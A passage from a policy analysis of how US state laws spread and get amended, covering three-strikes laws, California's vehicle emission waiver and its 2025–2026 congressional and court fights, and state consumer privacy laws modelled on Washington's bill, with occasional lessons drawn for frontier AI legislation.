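Strict laws can also prompt other states to follow. McMahon-Howard found that, for three of the four reforms, the remaining states were more likely to adopt when the changes already made around the country were more far-reaching. But the study measured those changes with a running national total that is the same for every state in a given year and can only rise, so any general shift in opinion over those decades would have produced much the same result.

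### What happens after a state adopts

Political scientists have paid less attention to amendment than to adoption. Karch and Cravens (2014), in *Rapid Diffusion and Policy Reform*, studied both for "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences, often life without parole, after a third serious conviction. Twenty-four states adopted one between 1993 and 1995, and many later amended theirs to be less strict.

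*States are less likely to reform "three strikes" laws* (2015) finds that states adopted these laws and later amended them for different reasons. Conservative states were more likely to adopt them, especially those with larger African-American populations, and so were states with a prison officers' union. The violent crime rate made no difference. A decade later ideology mattered less, and states were more likely to amend their laws if their budgets were in trouble or their neighbours had already amended theirs.

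Groups that gained from the laws strongly influenced which ones survived. Reform was especially unlikely in states that used their laws heavily and also had many private prisons or a prison officers' union. In California, the officers' union helped pay for the signature drive that put three strikes on the ballot in 1994. Several attempts to reform the law failed over the next 18 years, until voters narrowed it in 2012.

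The evidence on renewable electricity targets conflicts with the evidence on rape laws, because a modest first law did not stop states from strengthening it. *Policy innovation and change*, a dissertation on these laws, counts more than 207 amendments between 1995 and 2014. Most made small adjustments or raised the targets, and far fewer seriously weakened them. A study of new adoptions alone would have missed nearly all of these changes.

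Amendment may depend mostly on conditions at home. Carley, Nicholson-Crotty and Miller (2016), in *Adoption, reinvention and amendment of renewable portfolio standards in the American states*, found that states followed their peers when they adopted and designed renewable energy targets between 1996 and 2009, but that internal influences were stronger when they amended them. The three-strikes results partly conflict with this, since neighbours' reforms mattered there. For three of the four rape law reforms, each bordering state that had passed a reform made a state between 34 and 43 percent less likely to adopt it. McMahon-Howard had expected this only for controversial reforms, where a backlash next door might deter legislators, but it also held for the uncontroversial ones.

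Learning from results does not always lead to tighter rules, either. Medical aid in dying, which lets terminally ill patients obtain drugs to end their lives, was legal in eleven US jurisdictions by 2020. Legislators there had seen that the eligibility rules and safeguards could keep qualified patients from using the law, and *Medical Aid in Dying* (Pope, 2020) reports that state legislatures had begun to write more flexible ones. Legislators could see the patients who failed to get through the process, but not the abuses that the safeguards prevented. Frontier AI laws have the same imbalance, because companies can count the hours they spend on a report to the state but nobody can identify an accident that the report prevented.

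The three-strikes case suggests that a frontier AI rule could gain defenders if it creates paid work. Auditors hired for annual audits like those Illinois requires would have a reason to oppose the rule's repeal and to want other states to copy it. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework gives no outside firm a comparable financial interest.

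## Vehicle emission standards and the California effect

A state's rules can affect people in other states even if no other legislature copies them. A company that sells one product nationwide may find it cheapest to build every unit to the strictest rule it faces, and buyers in Ohio then get a product that meets California's standard. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car exhaust standards.

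Since 1977, federal law has let other states adopt California's car standards only if they change nothing, so they cannot modify the rules as states usually do when they copy each other's laws. For decades, this came close to ensuring that standards would tighten and not loosen. But it depended on a single federal permission, which the Trump administration and Congress have been trying to take away since early 2025.

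### When a company follows one state's rule everywhere

Vogel named the California effect as a counterpart to the "Delaware effect", in which states loosen their rules to attract companies, as Delaware did with corporate law. Strict rules can spread through trade because companies that want to sell in a strict market have to meet its rule. Once they have paid to do so, they gain if other governments adopt the rule too, because rivals that never sold in the strict market must then bear the same cost. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) made a similar argument about the European Union. It called the effect de facto when companies change their products and de jure when other governments change their laws, and only the de jure effect is policy diffusion.

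Bradford also set out five conditions for the effect, and California's car rules meet four of them comfortably. California is a large market, with roughly a tenth of US new-car sales. It has the capacity to write and enforce technical rules, in the California Air Resources Board, an agency with its own engineers and test laboratories. Its politicians have wanted strict rules since the smog of the 1950s. And the people the rules affect can't easily get away from them, since few Californians would move to Nevada for a different exhaust system. (A factory might move to escape a rule on factories.)

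The remaining condition is that separate versions for separate markets must cost a lot, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. Cars are a doubtful case. For years carmakers built a California version of many models and a "49-state" version for everyone else. Whether that pays depends on how much of the market the strict rule covers. Suppose meeting the strict rule adds c dollars to the cost of each car, the company sells N cars a year, the rule covers a share s of them, and running a second production version costs F dollars a year. The company does better with a single strict version when

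c × N × (1 − s) < F

A carmaker can save money by building cars to the looser rule for states without California's standard, but it then has to pay for making two versions. In an invented example, the looser rule saves $200 a car, the company sells 2 million cars a year nationwide, and making two versions costs $300 million a year. If only California, with a tenth of sales, has the stricter rule, the company saves $360 million on the other cars, so it builds two versions. If states with 40 percent of sales have the rule, the saving falls to $240 million and the company builds every car to California's standard. The switch comes at 25 percent. Formal copying and the California effect can therefore reinforce each other, because each state that adopts the rule makes it less profitable to sell dirtier cars in the states that don't.

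The California effect is mostly limited to standards that each car must meet. California has also required zero-emission vehicles to make up a set share of the cars each company sells in the state. A carmaker can meet that quota by sending more electric cars to Los Angeles and more petrol cars to Houston, so the quota has little effect in Texas unless Texas adopts it.

Car exports provide some of the best evidence for the California effect. Earlier statistical studies had lumped together whole economies, so Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, tested the effect on car emission standards. Countries that export more cars and parts to places with strict standards tend to have stricter standards themselves, and Franckx, in a review, calls the evidence for that link relatively strong. *EU effect*, a study from the European Commission's research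 centre, estimated from emissions data that European and North American standards had spread cleaner vehicles around the world through exports, whatever the importing country's own rules. But Europe and North America are much bigger markets than one state, and countries that export many cars may differ in other ways from those that export few.

Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, accepted that California had led on car standards and asked whether it also led other states on environmental policy generally. Using data on what businesses in each state spent on pollution control between 1977 and 1994, they found that California played a minor role at best. This fits Bradford's conditions well enough, because an Ohio steelworks can sell steel in California however much its chimneys pollute, so California's rules on chimneys give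 it no reason to change. The California effect seems to apply to certain products, and to be a weak guide to how much other states will copy California in general. For SB 53, the comparable question is whether an AI developer would find it cheaper to run one safety programme than several.

### Pork and the constitutional limit

A state law that changes how people in other states do business raises a constitutional question. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even where Congress has not legislated.

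In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork in the state if the breeding pigs lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and their farms raise almost none of it, so nearly all the new pens would have to be built elsewhere. Pork producers sued. They conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business beyond its borders.

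In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected a rule that would have barred nearly any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states. Many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere, and a company that chooses to sell in a state must normally obey that state's laws. The court then split five to four in California's favour over an older test, under which judges strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The four dissenters thought the producers had alleged a heavy enough burden for the case to continue. Some in the majority thought the alleged burden was too slight, and some thought judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

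After Ross, a state may set conditions on what companies sell there even if most of the cost falls on other states. It still may not favour its own businesses. Six of the nine justices kept the balancing test, so a law that imposes heavy costs elsewhere and brings little local benefit can still be challenged. Congress can also override any such law by statute, as it did with cars.

### The waiver for California

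In 1965 James Quigley, a federal health official, told senators that carmakers would struggle to design engines if Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania each set its own exhaust standard. "You would go out of your mind," he said. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) recounts the testimony and adds that by 1967 several states were preparing to follow California with standards of their own. Congress stepped in that year, cutting short the spread of state car standards before most of these states had finished writing theirs.

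Early discussions in Congress favoured preempting all fifty states. California's members negotiated an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). They cited the state's unusual air pollution and its head start. One of them, John Moss, called California a "unique laboratory" whose devices could later serve the whole country.

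Section 209 of the Clean Air Act (*State standards*, 2021) still contains the bargain. Section 209(a) bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. Section 209(b) requires the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done.

California does not have to persuade EPA that its standards are a good idea. It must determine that its standards, taken together, protect health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones, so one limit may be looser if the rest make up for it. EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds one of the following:

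- California's determination is arbitrary and capricious.
- California does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), which concerns matters such as technical feasibility, cost and the time the industry needs.

California has made more than 100 waiver requests since 1967. The Congressional Research Service counted one request that EPA refused, in 2008, and one waiver that it withdrew, in 2019. Both concerned greenhouse gases, and later administrations reversed both decisions.

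### The option for other states

Ten years later, Congress let the other states regulate new-vehicle emissions again. Section 177, added in August 1977 and printed in the U.S. Code as *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* (2001), lets a state enforce its own standards for new vehicles if it has an approved plan for areas with poor air quality. Those standards must be identical to California's, and California must hold a waiver for them for the model year they cover. The state doesn't need EPA's approval to adopt them.

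Both California and the copying state must also adopt the standards at least two years before the model year begins, so that carmakers have time to plan. The gap has usually been longer. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *States Adopting California's Clean Cars Standards* shows that Oregon adopted the greenhouse gas standards in 2006 and New Jersey in 2004, both for model year 2009.

In 1990 Congress prohibited states from taking any action that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one. States also may not restrict the sale of cars that meet California's standards. For example, if New York copied California's exhaust limits but required its own type of catalytic converter for cold weather, carmakers would have to build a separate New York car, which the 1990 amendment prohibits.

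Together these rules guarantee that carmakers never face more than two standards for the same feature of a car, however many states take part. Other states can choose whether to adopt California's standards but cannot change them.

### How far the standards spread

States were slow to use the option to adopt California's standards. New York and Massachusetts were the first, in the early 1990s, more than a decade after Congress created the option. Adoption sped up when California regulated greenhouse gases from cars under a 2002 law, the first of its kind in the country. Ten states adopted those standards between 2004 and 2006, before EPA had decided whether California itself could enforce them.

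Some counts from later years cover only the greenhouse gas standards or the zero-emission quotas, while the highest includes any state that has adopted at least one of California's car or truck standards. The California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022) gives shares of the national car market.

| Date | States following California | Share of the US market, including California | Source |
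|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | 10 adopt the greenhouse gas standards | not given | Maryland Department of the Environment |
| 2019 | 14 and Washington, DC have the greenhouse gas standards; 12 of the states also have the zero-emission quotas | not given | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2021 | states with the low-emission standards | 39.6% of new light-duty sales | California Air Resources Board |
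| December 2021 | states with the zero-emission quotas | 33.7% of new light-duty sales | California Air Resources Board |
| April 2025 | 17 and Washington, DC have at least one standard | 39.7% of new light-duty and 25.4% of new heavy-duty registrations | Congressional Research Service |

Forty-eight years after Congress let other states adopt California's standards, about a third of them had done so. That is far from national adoption and close to the plateau of fifteen or twenty states that DellaVigna and Kim's figures would suggest. But emission standards work through manufacturers, so the share of the market they cover matters more than the number of states. The adopting states include several large ones, and together with California they buy two in every five new cars.

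### Why the standards could rise together

Section 177 requires states that adopt California's emission standards to match them exactly for each model year. When California tightens a standard, those states must adopt the stricter version or return to the federal rule. By contrast, the western states that passed weak rape shield laws in the 1970s still had them three decades later, because nothing made their legislators reconsider them.

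California has repeatedly set new vehicle standards, including low-emission standards in 1990 and greenhouse gas standards in 2004. In 2013 it received a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars I, a package of greenhouse gas limits and zero-emission quotas for model years up to 2025. According to the California Air Resources Board's *California moves to accelerate to 100% new zero-emission vehicle sales by 2035*, the quotas in its successor, Advanced Clean Cars II, rise each year until 2035, when every new car and light truck sold in the state must be a zero-emission vehicle, a category that includes plug-in hybrids.

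Federal standards also became stricter for a time. In 2009 the Obama administration, California and the carmakers agreed to align the federal fuel economy rules, the federal greenhouse gas rules and California's rules, so that one fleet of cars could meet all three. California agreed to treat cars that met the federal greenhouse gas standards as meeting its own, and the carmakers dropped their lawsuit against the state. The federal agencies then issued progressively stricter standards for model years up to 2025. The carmakers' dislike of separate standards led to a stricter national rule because California already had the power to set its own standards. Without a waiver for California, the carmakers could have asked Congress for a single weak standard and would have had much less reason to bargain.

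### Why the spread stopped where it did

Limiting states to the federal standard or California's also keeps some states from following California. A state that wants a rule only slightly stricter than the federal one can't have it. In 1990, following California meant requiring cleaner exhaust. By 2022, it meant ending sales of ordinary petrol cars within thirteen years, which is harder to win support for in a state with long rural drives and few chargers. California lost some followers as its standards tightened. Eleven other states and Washington, DC adopted Advanced Clean Cars II, compared with seventeen states that had adopted at least one of California's standards.

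Virginia's governor announced in 2024 that the state would stop following California's rules when Advanced Clean Cars I expired at the end of that year, although the legislature had not repealed the 2021 law that tied Virginia to them. The Congressional Research Service still listed the state's position as legally disputed in 2025. In late 2023, Connecticut's governor withdrew a proposal to adopt the new quotas because it lacked legislative support.

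Other states kept the rule but delayed enforcing it. Advanced Clean Cars II required 35 percent of a company's model year 2026 sales to be zero-emission vehicles, and sales in most eastern states were far below that. Section 177 did not let those states adopt a lower percentage. In April 2025 Maryland's governor told regulators to hold off on penalties for the first two model years the rule covered there, and Vermont's governor ordered a pause in enforcement the following month. The text of these rules still matched California's, but their practical effect differed, a form of reinvention that measuring text reuse would not detect.

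The states that follow California's vehicle standards also all depend on its waiver. If EPA or Congress revokes it, seventeen states lose their rules along with California, without anyone having to sue them or persuade their legislatures. Separately written state laws are messier for companies, but they don't all depend on one federal permission. The frontier AI laws are written separately, with no federal statute keeping their wording the same and no waiver to revoke, although Congress could still preempt them directly.

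### The waiver withdrawn and restored

The waiver's weakness first showed in 2008, when the Bush administration rejected California's greenhouse gas standards. EPA reasoned that greenhouse gases mix evenly around the globe, so California had no local conditions that called for its own rule. The ten states that had copied the standards by 2006 could not enforce them. The Obama administration granted the waiver a year later. It considered whether California needed its own vehicle programme as a whole, and the state's smog clearly showed that it did.

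The disagreement is over what "such State standards" means in section 209(b). If it means each new rule, California must show a local problem that the rule would solve, which is hard for greenhouse gas rules because no single state can do much about global warming. If it means the whole programme, smog in Los Angeles justifies nearly anything California adds. EPA has switched between these readings depending on who was president.

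In September 2019 EPA and NHTSA (2019) withdrew the 2013 waiver for California's greenhouse gas standards and zero-emission quotas. EPA returned to the narrow reading of "compelling and extraordinary conditions". NHTSA, which sets federal fuel economy standards, argued that a carbon dioxide limit amounts to a fuel economy standard because a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns, and a 1975 law bars states from regulating fuel economy.

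When EPA withdrew the waiver, fourteen other states and Washington, DC lost their authority to enforce the standards along with California. EPA also announced that section 177 covered only local pollutants, such as those that cause smog. Under that reading, other states could not have adopted greenhouse gas standards even if California had regained its waiver.

As a result, the Air Resources Board's December 2021 list marked the applicable model years for other states' greenhouse gas and zero-emission rules as tentative or undetermined, "pending restoration of California authority". California regained that authority in March 2022, when EPA under President Biden reissued the waiver and NHTSA repealed its own part of the 2019 rule.

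Ohio and other states then sued, as did fuel producers. The states argued, among other things, that Congress may not give one state a power that it denies to the rest. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the case in 2024, partly because the fuel producers had not shown that a ruling in their favour would help them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the producers had the right to sue, which reopened their challenge.

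### Congress and the courts since 2025

By then opponents had found a faster route in the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation by simple majority, without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. The act then bars the agency from issuing substantially the same regulation again. In February 2025 EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that the agency would send Congress three California waivers granted under Biden, according to NACAA (2025), the association of state and local air quality agencies. The waivers covered a quota for zero-emission trucks, limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines, and Advanced Clean Cars II.

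The obvious difficulty was whether a waiver counts as a regulation. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, concluded that these waivers did not, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The House passed the three resolutions on 30 April and 1 May, the Senate followed on 22 May, and President Trump signed them on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day.

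A new president could undo the 2019 withdrawal but not the resolutions, because a later EPA may not grant substantially the same waiver unless Congress passes a new law. The other adopting states lost the new standards when California did, though they had no say over the waivers except through their members of Congress.

In June 2026 EPA tried to go further by sending Congress four older waivers, including one from 2009, that covered emissions from cars, trucks, and lawn and garden equipment. If the effort had succeeded, it would have barred California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction and told EPA to do what it could to restore the pre-June position. Howell wrote that the agency was asking the court to "engage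 in Orwellian doublethink", because it wanted to call the waivers rules when writing to Congress but ignore the consequences elsewhere.

The government appealed on 15 September, days after Howell also ruled against its transmission of California's rules on ocean-going ships and harbour craft, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republican senators backed the appeal on 4 November, arguing that the judge had intruded on Congress's control of its own procedures. By then the injunction had kept the Senate from holding the repeal vote it had expected in September, and the Senate had effectively run out of time under its rules, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*.

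### Where the car rules stand in December 2026

The four waivers for California's older emission standards that EPA sent to Congress in June remain in force while the appeal goes on. Congress cancelled the three waivers for the state's newest standards in 2025, and they are void unless a lawsuit by California and its allies succeeds. That lawsuit was still pending in November 2026.

No state can currently enforce a zero-emission quota for new cars. The quotas in Advanced Clean Cars I ended with model year 2025, and Congress blocked their replacements in Advanced Clean Cars II. California issued emergency rules to deal with the gap, but these do not extend the old quotas, as the carmakers' trade group noted in comments to the Air Resources Board (Auto Innovators, 2025). The states that adopted Advanced Clean Cars II still have rules identical to California's on their books, but neither they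 nor California can enforce them.

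## Privacy laws after California's Consumer Privacy Act

Every other state eventually followed California's 2002 data breach law and kept its basic design. Twenty-two states have followed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 with broad privacy laws, but nearly all of them started from a Washington State bill that technology companies had helped to shape. Most of the resulting laws were much weaker than California's, though several states have since tightened theirs.

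### Breach notification, from one state to fifty

California's breach law took effect in July 2003. It required organisations to tell California residents when an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal information. At first, personal information meant a name together with a Social Security, driving licence or bank account number. Organisations had to give notice without unreasonable delay, but the law set no fixed deadline.

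Other state legislatures showed little interest in breach notification laws until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as customers had obtained its records. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 people, all in California, because no other state required it to. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified roughly 110,000 more. Legislators could now see that their own residents might not have been told without a state law, and by the end of 2010 forty-six states had one. South Dakota and Alabama were the last to pass theirs, in March 2018.

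States that copied California's breach law kept the central duty to notify people but changed much of the rest, weakening some parts and strengthening others. Many let an organisation stay silent if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone, an exemption California never offered. Others went further than California by setting deadlines, such as 30 days in Florida, 45 in Alabama and 60 in South Dakota. California also widened its own law, adding medical information from 2008 and online passwords from 2014.

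SB 53, like the data breach notification laws, mostly requires disclosure, and the history of those laws suggests how it might spread. For two years, almost no other state followed California. More acted after a scandal showed that only Californians were being warned of breaches.

### The ballot threat and the 2020 initiative

The CCPA began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million collecting signatures for it, then offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a similar bill before the ballot deadline. The legislature passed one in about a week, and the governor signed it on 28 June 2018. Companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the initiative, because California's legislature generally cannot amend a voter-approved law unless that law allows it.

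The CCPA let Californians find out what data companies held about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. According to *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025), the law lacked provisions typical elsewhere in the world, such as extra protection for sensitive data and a right to correct errors, possibly because legislators wrote it in a rush.

Mactaggart returned with a second initiative in 2020, the California Privacy Rights Act, and 56 percent of voters approved it. It added the missing rights, limited how much data companies may collect and created a separate privacy agency. It also closed a gap that had let companies pass on data for targeted advertising without calling it a sale.

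*State of Privacy 2025* (2025), by the advocacy groups EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center) and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, notes that the initiative also stops the legislature from weakening these protections. This restriction applies only in California. Campaigners for frontier AI rules could try a ballot initiative in California or Massachusetts, but New York and Illinois don't let citizens put ordinary statutes on the ballot.

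### A template from a state that never passed it

When voters approved the 2020 initiative, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang predicted that it would "sweep the country", according to The Markup, a technology news outlet. The Washington Privacy Act spread instead. Washington's legislature considered that bill from 2019 but never passed it, largely because its members disagreed about whether residents should be able to sue.

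Virginia enacted a version of the Washington bill in 2021, about six weeks after its introduction. Colorado followed that year and Connecticut in 2022, both with additions, some from California. They widened the definition of a sale to include exchanges for something other than money, required companies to honour a browser signal that opts a user out everywhere, and gave teenagers more protection. What lobbyists and legislators now call the "Virginia model" and the "Connecticut model" are both versions of the Washington bill.

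By the end of 2025, every state law in Francis's count except California's followed Washington's framework. Those eighteen laws covered about 108 million people, compared with 39 million in California. Francis suggests that California's law changed too often to be a convenient model, since legislators, voters and regulators had all rewritten parts of it within a few years. Lobbying for the Washington framework may also have helped it spread.

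California still influenced the other states. Francis cites legal scholars who compared the bills and concluded that state legislators were responding more to the CCPA than to Europe's privacy regulation. The policy spread without much reuse of California's text. Frontier AI rules could spread the same way if another state's bill proved easier to copy than SB 53.

Twenty-three states have passed broad privacy laws, according to LaCasse in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. Nineteen had done so by the end of 2024 and none followed in 2025, so the spread seemed to have stopped within the range that DellaVigna and Kim's figures suggest. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont then passed laws in 2026. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24 states, apparently because it includes Florida, whose law mostly applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

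### The two templates clause by clause

All of these laws use an opt-out rule for ordinary personal data, so a company may use the data until the person objects. Under an opt-in rule, the company has to ask first. The table compares California's law with Virginia's and Connecticut's. Most of it comes from Johnson's *The State of Privacy* (2026), which compares 21 state laws for the technology think tank ITIF.

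| Clause | California | Virginia | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | Opt-out | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| Browser signal that opts out everywhere | Companies must honour it | No requirement | Companies must honour it |
| Private right of action (residents can sue) | Only after certain data breaches | None | None |
| Right to cure (time to fix a violation before a penalty) | At the regulator's discretion since 2023 | Guaranteed, 30 days | At the attorney general's discretion since the end of 2024 |
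| Data minimisation (limit on what companies collect) | What consumers would expect or have agreed to | What the company's disclosed purposes require | What the company's disclosed purposes require |
| Regulator | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Exemptions | Data that other privacy laws cover | Whole institutions, such as banks and hospitals | Whole institutions at first, since narrowed for finance |

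Virginia's law is stricter than California's on sensitive data, because it requires companies to get consent before using such data, but weaker on nearly everything else in the table.

A right to sue matters because it lets people enforce the law even when the attorney general has few lawyers to spare. California's is narrow, but a company that fails to secure sensitive data can owe each person affected between $100 and $750, so a breach that exposed a million Californians could cost $100 million or more. Johnson considers such suits a defect because they would bring companies baseless claims and discourage new products.

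Among state privacy rules with similar wording, those on data minimisation differ most in effect. Suppose a torch app collects its users' locations and sells them to advertisers, and its privacy policy says so. This is probably lawful under Virginia's rule, because the app needs the locations for the purpose it disclosed. Maryland's rule allows the app to collect only what is necessary to provide the product the user asked for, and a torch app works without location data.

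Connecticut and Vermont now use California's phrase "reasonably necessary and proportionate", and Johnson groups Connecticut's rule with California's and Maryland's. *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, disagrees. In both states the phrase still refers to whatever purposes the company has disclosed, so the torch app would probably remain lawful.

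### Who wrote the bills

Reporters traced much of the template to the companies it regulates. In 2021 The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* examined bills, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states and identified 14 states with bills that used the same industry-backed framework as Virginia's, or a weaker one. *Lawmakers push for federal data privacy law* (Dissent, 2021) summarizes a Reuters report from that November, based on confidential documents, that Amazon had drafted the Virginia legislation and had killed or undermined privacy bills in 25 states. An Amazon lobbyist had given the Virginia text to the senator who sponsored it.

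The Markup returned to the subject in May 2022 and found that companies had supplied draft language for bills in Utah, Virginia, Washington and Minnesota (republished in The Next Web, 2022). It also counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for the largest technology companies and their trade groups in 31 states that had considered privacy bills. The count seems to include anyone who represented those clients there on any subject, so it measures the clients' reach better than their effort on privacy.

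Legislators have described how the pressure worked. Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky senator, got a strong bill through the state Senate in 2023, but the next year Kentucky enacted a version of Virginia's law. Westerfield told a Vermont hearing that everyone recommended Virginia's law but "no one could explain why Virginia was the model". Shipan and Volden would call that imitation, although in this case someone was promoting Virginia's law.

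A lobbyist told Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov that companies could not easily comply with a law like Connecticut's and that one like Virginia's would suit Montana better. After hearing the same lobbyist tell Maryland legislators that the industry would be happy with Connecticut's version, Zolnikov strengthened the Montana bill.

These reports show where the text came from and that companies worked hard to spread it. They can't show what states would have passed otherwise. Some might have copied California, and others might still have no law, as Washington does. But a ready-made text helps explain how Virginia could pass a complicated statute in six weeks.

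### Scoring the laws

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund scored the nineteen state privacy laws that were in force or yet to take effect in December 2024. Of the 100 basic points, 22 are for state enforcement and rulemaking, 14 for data minimisation and 14 for a private right of action. Limits on further uses of data are worth 12, as are rules on profiling and risk assessment. The remaining 26 cover definitions, individual rights and similar matters. Laws can also gain bonus points, including ten for an independent privacy agency, and lose points for broad exemptions.

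California scored highest, with 69 (a B+), and nine states failed. Grouping the scores by the year each state first acted gives a rough test of whether later laws were stricter.

| Year | States and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California 69 | 69 |
| 2021–2022 | Colorado 42, Connecticut 22, Virginia 11, Utah 6 | 20 |
| 2023 | Oregon 31, Delaware 30, Montana 20, Texas 15, Indiana 11, Tennessee 6, Iowa 4 | 17 |
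| 2024 | Maryland 52, New Jersey 36, Minnesota 34, New Hampshire 22, Rhode Island 18, Kentucky 14, Nebraska 14 | 27 |

State privacy laws passed after California's were much less strict, though those passed in 2024 were somewhat stricter. The scores include amendments through the end of 2024, so Connecticut's 2022 law would have scored lower when it passed.

The recovery depended on which party controlled the legislature. All seven states with a C-minus or better had Democratic legislatures, and seven of the nine that failed had Republican majorities. The exceptions were Rhode Island and Virginia, and Virginia's legislature was Democratic when it passed the template. EPIC and PIRG report that lobbyists usually offered Virginia's text to Republican states and Connecticut's to Democratic ones.

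EPIC and PIRG are not neutral. EPIC wrote a model bill with Consumer Reports, PIRG endorsed it, and their scorecard gives points for the kind of provisions in that bill. The scorecard gives no data minimisation points for asking for consent, so Virginia's opt-in rule for sensitive data, its main advantage over California, adds little to its score. A panel with other priorities would have scored the two states closer together.

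Johnson's recommendations for a federal law are nearly the opposite of the scorecard's criteria. They leave out data minimisation, private suits and the browser signal, and they guarantee companies a right to cure. But EPIC and Johnson mostly agree about which states have which provisions, so the scores are usable as a rough measure of how much each law demands of companies, though not of whether the law is good.

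### The case for a common, weaker law

Businesses that operate nationally want state laws to match. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that differing definitions, exemptions and consent rules raise businesses' costs and create uncertainty. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) finds that the laws have more in common than not. A company that complies with Virginia's law already meets many of Indiana's requirements, which may have made Indiana's legislators more willing to pass their law.

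The wider reach of weak laws also matters. By EPIC and PIRG's scores, the eighteen laws based on Washington's framework average about 22 points. Multiplying points by population is crude, but it gives 2.3 billion for the 108 million people those laws covered and 2.7 billion for California. So even on their critics' scale, these laws together provide more than four-fifths as much protection as California's. The critics would reply that the points can't be added this way, because a right that hardly anyone uses protects nobody, however many states grant it.

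Compliance costs are a reason for states to pass similar laws, but not weak ones in particular. Companies would have saved as much from uniformity if every state had copied California. The Montana episode also suggests that lobbyists cared about more than uniformity, since the same person asked one state for Virginia's rules and accepted Connecticut's in another. OpenAI's case for a single standard like the Illinois law likewise explains why states should agree, but not why they should agree on that level of strictness.

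### Whether the first version stuck

EPIC and PIRG warned that the more states adopted an industry-backed text, the harder it would be for any state to depart from it. McMahon-Howard's evidence on rape laws suggests a similar pattern, in which a weak first reform made a strong one less likely. Privacy law is a good test of the warning because many states started with the same text and have had several years to amend it.

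Some later adopters of the template passed stricter laws. Maryland started from the same base text in 2024 and added its strict limit on data collection, a ban on selling sensitive data and a ban on targeted advertising to minors. The same year, Minnesota gave people the right to question a decision that a company made by profiling them. But Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* found that where those two states departed from earlier laws in 2026, they mostly reduced companies' duties.

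States that already had laws tightened them too. Nine states amended theirs in 2025, when no new state passed one, and by September 2026 more than half of the 23 states with laws had amended them at least once, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. Connecticut amended its law in 2023, 2025 and 2026, first adding protections for minors and health data, then rules on profiling.

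In September 2026, Delaware's governor signed amendments to the state's privacy law that lower the threshold for covering a company from 35,000 residents' data to 10,000. They also forbid the sale of sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer requested and the customer consents. MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the advertising industry opposed the measure.

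Some of the new provisions spread among states much as whole laws do. Connecticut copied Minnesota's right to question profiling decisions in 2025 but limited the rights to correct the data and demand a new decision to housing cases. Vermont adopted Connecticut's narrower version in 2026.

The weakest privacy laws have changed the least. Johnson's June 2026 tables show that eight of the nine states with failing scores still guarantee companies a right to cure violations, as do Oklahoma and Alabama. Every other state in Johnson's comparison lets its regulator decide whether to offer a chance to cure. Five of those states once guaranteed it, some under original laws that set an expiry date for the guarantee. Montana's guarantee lapsed in April 2026 without another vote, which suggests that an expiry date could help tighten a frontier AI law when a legislature won't accept the stricter rule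 at once.

States with weak privacy laws have made narrower changes. In spring 2026 Virginia moved to ban the sale of precise location data, and Kentucky extended its protection of sensitive data to technology that recognises what people are watching, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026). Both steps are progress, but neither changes who can enforce the law or how.

The private right of action has been the hardest provision to add. Of the 21 laws that Johnson compared, only California's allows residents to sue, and only after a data breach. Vermont's legislature passed a bill in 2024 with a limited right to sue and limits on data collection like Maryland's, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, and the Senate fell a few votes short of an override.

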